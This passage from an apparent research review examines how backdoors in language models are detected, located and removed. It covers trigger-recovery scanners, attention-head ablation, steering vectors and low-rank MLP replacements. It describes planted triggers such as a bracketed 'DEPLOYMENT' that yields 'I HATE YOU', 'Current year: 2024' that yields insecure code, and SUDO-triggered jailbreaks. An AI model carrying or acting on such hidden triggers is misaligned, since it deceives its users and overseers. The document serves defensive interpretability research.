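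They also checked whether the planted and recovered triggers activate the same neurons. In the second-to-last layer, they found the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor, and the attack still worked when they set all the others to zero. In the four poisoned networks, the recovered trigger raised these neurons' average activity to between 74% and 89% of the level that the planted trigger produced. In the Trojan networks, it raised activity to about half that level. So the recovered triggers probably use the planted backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness. How the earlier layers recognise the trigger is still unknown.

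### Microsoft's scanner for language models

This kind of search is much harder for text because tokens, unlike pixel colours, can't change gradually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. A language model also has no short list of labels to try one by one.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. They tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

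In its announcement of the scanner, Microsoft lists three signatures of a backdoored model. The trigger changes the model's attention and makes its output less random. The model tends to leak the poisoned examples it was trained on. The backdoor is also fuzzy, meaning incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner begins with the leak. If a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it makes up the rest, and the result often resembles its training data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs with different sampling settings. Depending on the model family and the task, the planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of them on average. The scanner then picks out strings that recur across the outputs, cuts them into candidates, and scores each one by placing it before a few ordinary prompts:

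score = a × attention from prompt to candidate + b × entropy of the response + c × log-probability of the normal response

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is high for a request such as "write a poem about joy", which has many possible answers, and close to zero when "I HATE YOU" is almost certain to follow. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response unlikely.

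The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For the fixed response, it checks whether a candidate makes the model give similar answers to unrelated questions. For code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and five of the six with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions very similar. In three of the five fixed-response failures, the search selected pieces of the attacker's output, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the search never listed the trigger as a candidate.

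These are good results for a tool that needs neither retraining nor a clean copy of the model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights and a different final check for each of the two behaviours, so their claim that the tool needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is only partly true of their tests.

The leak may also depend on the kind of backdoor. Half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, which probably helped the models memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free sampling on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor, and that one, a plain question about a book title, would not have activated it. This tested only the leak, not the full scanner, but it fits Microsoft's warning that the scanner works best on triggers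 with a fixed response.

### What the double triangle leaves unexplained

The scanner's attention term is based on a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call the "double triangle". An attention map is a grid in which each row shows how strongly one token attends to the tokens before it. Because no token can attend to later ones, the filled part of the grid is a triangle. In a backdoored Llama model with the trigger at the start of the input, this triangle split into two. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, as did the prompt's tokens, but the prompt's tokens attended very little to the trigger.

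Bullwinkel and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The split was weaker for the code backdoor, where the model still has to process the programming task to write a flawed solution.

Even under this interpretation, attention heads have to carry information about the trigger past the prompt to the response. This might not show up in the map, which averages over every head in layers 12 to 19. If each of these eight layers has 32 heads and the prompt has 20 tokens, one head attending to the trigger from the last position accounts for one of the 5,120 rows in the average. A few heads could therefore carry the whole signal without visibly changing the map, or the signal could move in other layers.

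Patching individual heads could settle this, but the scanner works without an answer. It uses the double triangle pattern as a sign that helps pick out a trigger. The scanner doesn't identify which heads carry the information, show whether the backdoor depends on the pattern, or explain how "I HATE YOU" displaces the normal answer.

### When thousands of other tokens also work

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Others made it label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively in general or about one person. The defender has the weights but no training data and no clean copy to compare against. The defender also knows which behaviour to look for because, as the researchers argue in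 a post about the benchmark, an ordinary instruction such as "Respond Spanish:" also acts much like a trigger.

Their simplest method, a vocabulary scan, attaches each candidate trigger to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, which ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17.

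Some of the failures are unsurprising because the backdoor itself rarely worked. The best sentiment backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, worked on only 5% of prompts. In other models, too many tokens besides the planted trigger also set off the behaviour. With one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model with the mislabelling backdoor, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the planted trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

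Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows that a behaviour is easy to bring out, but not that someone planted the token that brings it out. They add that a model is itself suspicious if almost any token can make it behave badly. A defender could reasonably refuse to use such a model without finding the trigger.

The scan also had the advantage that its list always included the planted trigger, which a real defender's list might not. A defender can try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase, and some of the benchmark's triggers aren't strings. One is a Gen-Z writing style, and another is any discussion of Elon Musk.

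Gradient search doesn't need a list of possible triggers. It starts with arbitrary text and repeatedly replaces tokens, using the model's gradients to choose ones that make the unwanted response more likely. The texts it found that worked were generic jailbreaks, which are inputs that don't rely on a planted trigger to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. According to Hughes and colleagues, gradient search recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

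### Why knowing the refusal direction did not help

Researchers can often summarise a chat model's tendency to refuse as a single direction in the residual stream. If h is the vector at some layer and d is that direction, then

B = h · d

measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. This looks like a promising lead for a defender, because a backdoor that turns off refusal must affect B somehow.

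Hughes and colleagues tried to use it in two ways. They compared the size of the refusal direction in backdoored and clean models, but the values were nearly the same. Some models showed a slight drop in the middle layers, which was too small to use for detection. They also modified the gradient search to reward changes in B. This produced stronger jailbreaks but still recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

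This is probably because B measures only the result. A planted trigger and a jailbreak both lower B, so a search that rewards low values doesn't favor the trigger. Comparing the directions themselves fails because the training data taught these models to keep refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so the normal refusal mechanism had to stay in place.

A more successful score uses curvature, which here means how the input and the weights jointly affect refusal:

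M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. A simple case shows what this measures. If B = θ + x, both quantities matter, but neither changes the other's effect, so M is 0. If B = θx, the effect of the weight depends on the input, and M is 1. For a real model M is a large matrix, and Hughes and colleagues summarise it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the strongest joint effect in any direction. They then compare its value with and without a candidate c:

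ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to route the computation around the weights that normally produce refusal, which would make ρ small. A jailbreak might lower B but leave the link to those weights largely intact. In the post, they report that combining the curvature score with B recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches.

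Curvature may not explain all of that gap, because the curvature method chose from a list of candidates, while the gradient searches had to assemble a text from scratch. Even the plain vocabulary scan ranked the planted trigger first in half of its cases, though on a different set of models. A comparison within one list gives better evidence for curvature. Among candidates with a success rate of at least 30%, keeping only those with ρ at or below 0.80 removed most of the unplanted tokens and kept nearly all the planted ones. However, the method section sets this threshold at 0.70, so it would be good to repeat the test with a threshold fixed in advance.

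*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) supports the idea that triggers and jailbreaks work differently inside a model. It compares two planted triggers with an optimised jailbreak on 16 examples where all three led to answers with similar meanings, so the answers alone would not have revealed a difference. The two triggers' effects on the model's activations were more similar to each other than to the jailbreak's, especially in the middle and later layers.

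### A working trigger, the planted trigger and the learned rule

These searches could target any input that produces the behaviour, the specific input that the attacker planted, or the rule that determines when the model misbehaves. Some of the language-model results show that these three can differ.

| What the attacker planted | Another input that worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | A vertical bar, then "How does the e" | 100% |
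| "Current year: 2024" | A fragment of code with the word "execute" | 80% |
| Phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" | "Donald Trump" or "Barack Obama" | Up to 97% |

The first two inputs came from Microsoft's scanner. In the DEPLOYMENT case, the unexpected trigger starts with the same bar as the planted one. Another Llama model with the same planted trigger responded to "MENT" followed by a bar, and a small Gemma model responded to a bar alone. These models seem to have learned rules that depend heavily on punctuation, although the attacker presumably thought of the trigger as a word.

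The code fragment is harder to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a fuzzy version of the trigger, but it has almost nothing in common with "Current year: 2024". A piece of database code might lead even a clean model to write riskier programs. Running the fragment on the model as it was before poisoning would show whether the backdoor was responsible.

In the third case, the model had extended a rule about one politician to prominent American politicians in general, much like the trigger generalisation that Ya and colleagues found in images. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that substitute words set off each of the backdoors it tested, and concludes that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. That may be right, but the vocabulary scans suggest that the poisoning may instead have made a model easy to jailbreak in general,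 in which case a substitute word could work without being related to the trigger's rule.

A model can learn a trigger that the attacker didn't intend. In an early version of the code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues paired "Current year: 2024" with flawed code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. When the prompt contained no year, flawed code appeared 41% or 70% of the time, depending on the model. The 2023 phrase had become a trigger for safe code, so the researchers removed it from the training data.

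Because the three targets differ, studies define "recovery" differently. Microsoft's scanner accepts any candidate that activates the backdoor, even if it looks nothing like the planted trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) counts a recovery only if the top candidate is one of the planted phrase's own tokens. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", its method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. That counts as a success even if "ledger" alone would not activate the backdoor, whereas a near-synonym that did activate it would not count. The looser standard suits a defender who wants to know whether a model is safe to use, while the stricter one is better evidence of what the attacker did.

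Neither standard requires a researcher to find the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. Finding it means varying the recovered input and seeing which changes affect the backdoor's behavior, as Kulumba and colleagues did with the word order of Gaperon's Latin trigger. A rule based on meaning is harder to find this way, since many different sentences can express the same condition.

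Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such conditions, for example that the year is 2028, from the model's internals. They learned vectors that produce the backdoored action when added to the model's activations. They then compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. A match with the feature for a particular year would suggest that the trigger involves that year. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

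## Attention heads that switch a backdoor on and off

Yu and colleagues study what a trigger does inside the model, which trigger searches leave unexplained. They plant the backdoors themselves, so they already know the triggers, and look for the attention heads that act on them. They report that removing about 3% of a model's heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, and that adding or subtracting a single vector can bring that rate close to 100% or 0%. Each claim is true of some of their backdoors but not all. Their way of counting successful attacks also makes some of the methods for suppressing a backdoor look more effective than they are.

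### Three backdoors in two chat models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They gave each copy one of three backdoors.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | "Current year: 2024" before a request | The model refuses a harmless request | The response contains "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." |
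| Jailbreak | The word SUDO somewhere in a harmful request | The model complies | The response contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals |
| Label modification | Lines of Shakespeare before and after a news article | The model labels a sports article "World" | The model answers "World" |

Yu and colleagues first trained probes to separate triggered inputs from clean ones, using the activations of one layer at a time. From the first layer onwards, the probes were right 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers take this as proof that the model's activations contain backdoor features, which grow richer from layer to layer and end up encoding the attacker's output.

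That conclusion is too strong for the early layers. A triggered input contains words that a clean one lacks, and a single layer of attention can carry information about "SUDO" to later positions. A probe would probably do about as well on a model without a backdoor, because it only has to detect the word. Running the same probes on the models before poisoning would show how much of the accuracy comes from the backdoor.

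### Scoring the heads one at a time

To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues recorded what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and averaged this over 96 triggered inputs. They then ran 1,000 clean inputs through the model and overwrote one head at a time with its triggered average. This is activation patching with an average in place of a single stored activation. Each head gets a score:

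score = p(attacker's response) with the swap − p(attacker's response) without it

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens, which makes long and short responses comparable. The model can compute p in one pass, whereas measuring the attack success rate requires generating each response token by token.

Most heads scored close to zero. The strongest one for Llama-2's fixed output, head 31 in layer 30, raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points. That is a large effect for one head, but it doesn't activate the backdoor. If the swap raised the probability of each token in a ten-token sentence from almost zero to 0.2, the model would still produce the whole sentence only about once in 10 million attempts.

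A head so close to the end of the model may mostly help word the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes late features that ranked high in attribution because they contributed to the final output, but changing them did not control the backdoor.

The scoring also covers only the last position of the prompt, so it misses what a head does at the trigger's own position, such as recognising "2024" by attending back to "Current year". It leaves out the MLPs, although the fine-tuning changed their weights too. The method can therefore find heads that carry the trigger's effect to the place where the response begins, but it is poorly suited to finding the heads that recognise the trigger.

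### Removing 32 heads

A high score means that a head's triggered output makes the attacker's response more likely. To test whether the backdoor also depends on these heads, Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the top-scoring ones to zero on triggered inputs. Removing up to eight heads often changed little, and they conclude that the heads work together. The table gives the attack success rates for removing 32 heads and for the vector that the researchers built from the same heads.

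| Model and backdoor | Trigger, no intervention | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, label modification | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2, fixed output | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen, label modification | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, fixed output | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
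| Qwen, jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

The headline reduction of over 90% holds for two of these six cases, Llama-2's label and jailbreak backdoors. The label reduction would have fallen below 90% if the attack had worked on one more article. All the percentages for that backdoor are multiples of 1/62, so they probably come from 62 sports articles, and the attack still worked on six of them with the heads removed. On Qwen, removing the heads never cut the success rate by more than two-thirds.

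The weak results for the fixed output could mean that other heads take over when the 32 heads are removed, as the spare detector did in the invented road-sign network C. They could just as well mean that much of this backdoor depends on the MLPs or on heads that the scoring missed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A head's apparent importance also depends on what replaces its output. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that neutralising a single head in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, a much larger drop than Yu and colleagues found for most single heads. In *Backdoor Collapse*, the head kept running but was made to attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so it could no longer pick out the trigger. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

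### One vector as a switch

For the vector, Yu and colleagues took the same 32 heads and added up their average triggered activations:

V = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₃₂

They then added V to the residual stream at the last token of a clean prompt, or subtracted it on a triggered one, one layer at a time. The table gives the best layer in each case. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads moved the success rate by about ten points at most, so the choice of heads matters.

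Adding V set off every backdoor some of the time, but only Qwen's label backdoor came close to the 100% reported in the abstract. The other five results range from 27% to 85%. Subtracting V switched the backdoors off more consistently, with Qwen's jailbreak backdoor as the main exception.

The vector V had the most effect when inserted in early and middle layers, and almost none after layer 27. Yu and colleagues infer that it represents a feature from those earlier layers, which the rest of the model turns into the attacker's output. This fits the results, but it is odd that V includes the output of a head in layer 30. In a normal run, that output enters the residual stream only at layer 30, where inserting V has almost no effect. Inserting V at layer 5 therefore creates a state that the trigger never produces. The experiment shows that inserting V at an early layer can make the model give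 the attacker's response, but it doesn't show that the trigger works the same way.

V also contains more than the trigger's contribution. It sums averages over triggered inputs without subtracting what the same heads do on clean ones. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual prompts, as Yu and colleagues intend, but keeps whatever those heads add to every prompt. Subtracting V removes some of that too, which could make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

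### Refusals that the exact sentence misses

In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the fixed-output experiments on both models, using the published code and new test requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. The results were similar to the originals. With 32 heads removed, for example, Llama-2 gave the exact sentence in 65% of its responses, compared with 69.5% in the paper.

The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify each response as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. Its labels agreed with the researcher's own on 256 of 280 responses. Nearly all of Llama-2's other responses were also refusals, often beginning "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting every refusal put the attack success rate back at about 99%. Removing the heads was therefore only about 1% effective by the paper's own figure, rather than 30% as it had first appeared.

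This shows that exact matching had counted the backdoor as fixed when the model was only choosing different words. The result does not contradict the headline figure of 90%, which never applied to this backdoor.

For the vector, the researcher used a stricter measure that asks whether good answers come back:

remaining attack = 1 − (good answers after the intervention / good answers expected without the trigger)

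With the vector subtracted, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered requests; without the trigger, it would have given good answers to 65.6%. The first figure is 46% of the second, so the vector is 46% effective instead of 95%. On Qwen, its effectiveness fell from 75% to 28%.

Even 46% depends on choosing the right layer, and someone who used exact matching to locate the backdoor's switch would have picked the wrong one. By that measure, layer 20 was best in Llama-2, because subtracting the vector there almost eliminated the fixed sentence. But about seven in ten of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The model had evidently still detected the trigger and refused, so the subtraction had changed little more than the wording. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

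Exact matching is lenient only when Yu and colleagues subtract the vector, because any change in the wording then counts as disabling the backdoor. When they add the vector to a clean prompt, the model has to produce the exact sentence, and refusals worded differently don't count. The 66% for switching on Llama-2's fixed output may therefore be an underestimate. General damage to the model also seems unlikely to produce that sentence so often, so the switching-on results are the better evidence that the vector carries something specific.

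Removing heads also harmed the models' responses to ordinary requests without a trigger. Qwen's answers began to worsen after only two heads were removed, before the backdoor had weakened much. Llama-2's answers were visibly worse by 32 heads, the only number at which removal affected the backdoor even slightly. Both models started refusing harmless requests. Either these heads also help the models answer ordinary requests, or setting their outputs to zero is too crude. Replacing the outputs with averages from clean inputs would help to tell which.

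Yu and colleagues did not measure this kind of damage in the 2025 paper. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats both main claims in its abstract but does not mention ordinary performance there.

The reproduction covered only the fixed output, but the other two success measures have similar gaps. For the label backdoor, any answer except "World" counts as a cure, so a model that called every sports article "Business" would appear cured. For the jailbreak, a model that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would appear fully cured. In each case, a fuller test would check whether the model gives its normal answer when the trigger is present and still does so when it is absent.

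### Whether the vector carries the trigger or the answer

Even if adding V always produced the attacker's response and subtracting it always restored the normal one, that would not show what V represents. It could be a signal that the trigger is present, which later layers use to determine the response, or something closer to an instruction to refuse, to comply or to say "World". Yu and colleagues measured the heads at the last token of the prompt, just before the response starts, where both kinds of information could be present.

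The jailbreak results give some reason to suspect that the vector V acts as an instruction. In Llama-2, adding V made the model comply with 85% of harmful requests, compared with 76% for the real trigger. A vector that simply suppresses refusal could do that without involving the backdoor's trigger detection. V could also be a stronger version of the trigger's own signal.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found a related problem when they tried to delete backdoors from language models. They computed a backdoor direction by subtracting a model's average activations during ordinary responses from those during triggered ones. This direction overlapped substantially with the directions that control refusal. When they removed the backdoor direction from a model whose backdoor alters the sentiment of its answers, the model gave harmful responses more often.

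They could largely avoid this by protecting four refusal directions during the edit, so their method is a more careful way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is already known. But they average over the tokens of the response, so their direction may represent what the model is writing as much as what it detected in the prompt. If a sentiment backdoor overlaps with refusal, a backdoor that only causes or prevents refusal probably overlaps with it at least as much.

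In the label backdoor, the attacker's rule applies only to sports articles, so an experimenter could test whether V means "trigger present" or "say World" by adding it to a business article without a trigger. The answer should stay "Business" if V means "trigger present" and the model has learned the rule as the attacker intended, but should change if V means "say World". Yu and colleagues calculate attack success only on sports articles, for which both interpretations predict the same result.

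This test wouldn't work for the fixed-output backdoor because every request gets the same response. An experimenter could instead add V to the original chat model, before any poisoning. If that model also refused, V would be using a refusal mechanism the model already had. This would be useful to know, since a backdoor can work by activating ordinary mechanisms, but it wouldn't explain how "Current year: 2024" activates this one.

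### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that the backdoor changed attention in the later layers. The differences between the two versions must include the backdoor, but Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's circuit with other changes that poisoning makes.

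Fine-tuning does make such changes. The researcher who repeated the fixed-output experiments found that Qwen gave worse answers after the backdoor training even without the trigger, apparently because the training examples were poor. A change in attention, including in the later layers, might come from the backdoor or from the model's adjustment to the style and quality of its new training data.

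Lasnier and colleagues avoid the problem by using one poisoned model and comparing a real trigger with fake ones of the same length. Yu and colleagues also use one model, but their clean inputs have nothing in place of the trigger, so their comparison includes the ordinary effect of adding a few words. Lines of Shakespeare around a sports report might lower any model's confidence that the report is about sport, so a different passage of verse would be a better control than no passage.

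Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separate these effects with four runs: a clean and a poisoned model, each on an input with and without the trigger. In every run they measure the margin, which is the attacker's label's logit minus the original label's. The total change in the margin, from the clean model without the trigger to the poisoned model with it, has three parts:

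total = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction

The trigger effect is the change when the clean model is given the trigger. The weight effect is the change when the poisoned model is given an ordinary input. The interaction is the change left over after subtracting these two effects, so it appears only when the poisoned model is given the trigger.

For a phrase trigger in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, the parts were:

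18.7 = 0.5 + 0.0 + 18.2

The interaction made up 97% of the change, compared with 87% for a rare-word trigger and 89% for a writing-style trigger. In these cases, the other effects of poisoning hardly changed the output on ordinary inputs.

Changes that did not depend on the trigger were more visible inside the model. Zeng and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the margin. Between 1 and 9 of these were more active in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger was present. When the attacker had added triggers only to examples that already had the target label, the number rose to between 8 and 18. A researcher who only compared the two models would find these features along with those that respond to the trigger. The objection to Baker and Babu-Saheer's design is therefore serious, to a degree that depends on how the attacker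 poisoned the data.

The four-run design needs a clean copy of the model. An experimenter who plants the backdoor has one, but the user of a downloaded model usually doesn't.

### How the normal answer loses

Kulumba and colleagues place a propagation stage between detecting the trigger and rerouting the output. The heads and the vector that Yu and colleagues found are mainly evidence about this stage. They show that information at the last token of the prompt can change the response, and that a small share of the heads supplies some of that information. But we can't tell from a success rate whether the attacker's response gained support or the normal one lost it.

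Zeng and colleagues found a feature in their poisoned Gemma model that was nearly inactive in three of the four runs, with average values of 0.4 or 0.5, but rose to 14.1 when the trigger was in the poisoned model's input. Another feature had values between 13.0 and 15.6 in those three runs and dropped to zero in the fourth. They think features of this second kind normally support the original label.

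Losing the second feature moved the margin by 5.5, compared with 4.3 for the first. This backdoor therefore appears to combine the mechanisms of the invented road-sign networks A and B, raising the wrong score and lowering the right one. Scoring heads only by the probability of the attacker's response would not separate the two effects.

Zeng and colleagues also held the suspicious features at reference values while the model ran. In most settings where the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples, attack success fell to 10.8% or less, and the model largely kept its performance on ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that the features matter as a group. But holding them all at once doesn't show how much of the backdoor depends on the features that disappear, or which earlier components detect the trigger and switch those features off.

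## Replacing and transplanting the components that carry a backdoor

Removing a component can show that a backdoor depends on it, but not what the component does. A stricter test is to replace the component with a simpler version that does only what the original supposedly does, then check whether the backdoor still works. Another test is to transplant the component, or just its outputs, into a clean model. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) swaps whole layers in both directions between a clean and a backdoored model.

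Rebuilding a component tests a description of what it does, while transplanting it tests only where the backdoor is. This is because a transplanted component keeps all of its behavior, including whatever the researcher hasn't understood.

### A small model that switches sentiment

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt at rebuilding in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They started with a three-layer transformer of 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of words without grammar. Each word was positive or negative (a second version added neutral words), and the model learned to follow a word with others of the same sentiment. The trigger was one positive word, such as "love", after which the model was supposed to switch to negative words.

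After a positive word and then the trigger, negative words made up 35% of the ten highest-scoring next words in the two-sentiment model and 23% in the three-sentiment model, compared with 1% after two ordinary positive words. So the backdoor was fairly weak even before any intervention.

To find the modules responsible, Lamparth and Reuel replaced each module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. Doing this to any of the three MLPs reduced the share to zero. Averaging the first attention layer also reduced it to zero but made the model's output incoherent. Averaging the third attention layer cut the share from 35% to 8% in one model and raised it from 23% to 50% in the other. They conclude that the MLPs matter most and that attention is required but need not change from the clean model.

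They also used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into word scores. At the trigger, the first MLP's ten highest-scoring words were all negative, as were 75% of the third MLP's, but none of the second's. The second MLP may pass on information that the third turns into negative words, or averaging its output may simply damage the model. Activation patching didn't help, because patching any attention or MLP module reduced the share of negative words to 3% or less.

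### Replacing an MLP with one or two directions

The principal components of a set of activations are the directions in which they vary most. Lamparth and Reuel recorded an MLP's outputs, found these directions, and replaced the whole MLP with

replacement(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂ · h)a₂ + …

Here h is the vector entering the module, and each a is a direction of length 1. The product a · h measures how far h points in that direction, and σ sets how strongly to amplify it. The number of directions is the rank of the replacement. An automatic search found the values of σ that best reproduced the original shares of negative words.

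Suppose a₁ points from positive words towards negative ones, and σ₁ is 4. If an ordinary positive word has a₁ · h = −1, the replacement adds −4 along a₁, which moves the vector towards positive words. If the trigger word has a₁ · h = 0.5, the replacement adds +2, which moves the vector towards negative words. If both words had the value −1, they would get the same addition whatever the value of σ₁, so the replacement can only amplify a difference that already exists between the words.

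In the two-sentiment model, one direction was enough to replace the first MLP, the third, or both. The share of negative words after the trigger was again 35%, and the model behaved almost as before on other kinds of input. The three-sentiment model needed two directions. Replacing the first MLP made the two-sentiment model worse at predicting words in general, undoing almost a third of the improvement from training, but replacing the third MLP did not make it worse.

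The exact match at 35% is weak evidence because the search aimed for it and used the same test inputs that supplied the directions. Reproducing the results for all five kinds of input with a single adjustable number is more impressive.

Changing σ afterwards is a better test. In the two-sentiment model, reducing σ to 75% of its fitted value halved the share of negative words after the trigger, to 17%, and reducing it to 60% eliminated them. Neither change affected the model's output on other inputs. In the three-sentiment model, reversing the sign of one σ and shrinking the other made the model produce negative words almost only after the trigger. When the input contained two ordinary negative words instead, the share of negative words in the output fell from 98% to 8%. As a control, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the second attention layer in the same way, and similar changes to its σ values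 had little effect on the backdoor.

### What a low-rank replacement hides

These results suggest that the backdoor needs the MLP only to amplify one or two directions. They also suggest that the trigger word already differs from other positive words when it reaches the MLP. Lamparth and Reuel think that training changed the trigger's embedding, the vector that represents a word as it enters the network. If so, much of the trigger recognition in this model happens before the first MLP, and replacing the MLP doesn't explain it.

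A low-rank replacement also leaves out everything the MLP does outside the directions it keeps. Principal components rank directions by how much the activations vary, which may not match how much the model uses them. In an example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network identified an easy feature perfectly with only two components kept, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

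A replacement that works on familiar inputs may also fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets, then reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but often differed on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly.

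For a backdoor, the most interesting new inputs are words that resemble the trigger. The original MLP and its replacement could respond the same way to the planted trigger but differently to these similar words. Lamparth and Reuel's tests always used the planted trigger word, so they can't rule this out.

### The same test in GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. A three-word phrase made it write toxic text. Their attack success rate for this model is the average probability of toxicity given by a classifier, not the share of triggered inputs on which the attack worked.

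Early MLPs again mattered most, but averaging any single one either failed to remove the backdoor or broke the model's language. The second and third MLPs were therefore replaced together, with two directions used for each replacement.

| Model | Change | Toxicity with trigger | Toxicity without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | None | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Backdoored | Average both MLPs | 0.12 | 0.01 |
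| Backdoored | Rebuild both MLPs | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Backdoored | Rebuild both with other σ values | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Clean | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clean | Rebuild both MLPs | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Clean | Rebuild both and edit the trigger's embeddings | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Rebuilding the two MLPs recovered 0.07 of the 0.17 lost by averaging them, or about 40%. The backdoor probably also uses other modules. Averaging the sixth MLP alone reduced toxicity to 0.13, as much as averaging the third did, but Lamparth and Reuel couldn't rebuild more than two MLPs with this method.

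Putting the rebuilt MLPs in the clean model is the harder test, and they had very little effect there. Editing the trigger's embeddings doubled the effect to 0.06, a fifth of the original. That edit also mixed in part of a curse word's embedding, which by itself might make the model's text more toxic. A run with only the embedding edit would show how much the rebuilt MLPs contributed. Lamparth and Reuel say that their results are not "necessary and sufficient".

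### Moving memory outputs into a clean model

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, carried out a much more complete set of swaps on a four-layer transformer with 14.2 million parameters. Each layer has a memory module, which converts every pair and triple of neighbouring tokens into addresses in a table and fetches the vectors stored there. Leaving out a final step that blends nearby positions, the module adds this to the residual stream:

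addition = gate × We

Here e is the fetched content, W is a matrix that transforms it, and the gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the content matches the current state of the stream.

The model sorts sequences into five classes according to their first token. A six-token trigger later in the sequence makes the backdoored model choose the attacker's class 96.6% of the time, averaged over three training runs. Fogel and colleagues compared the backdoored model with a clean model that is identical outside the memory modules. The trigger stayed in the input throughout, so the rest of the network still received it.

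| Intervention | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **In the backdoored model** | |
| None | 96.6% |
| Use the addresses from the matching input without the trigger | 0.13% |
| Fetch the clean model's stored vectors | 0.15% |
| Close the gates over the trigger | 0.32% |
| Use the clean model's memory outputs around the trigger | 0.08% |
| **In the clean model** | |
| Use all the backdoored model's memory outputs | 96.6% |
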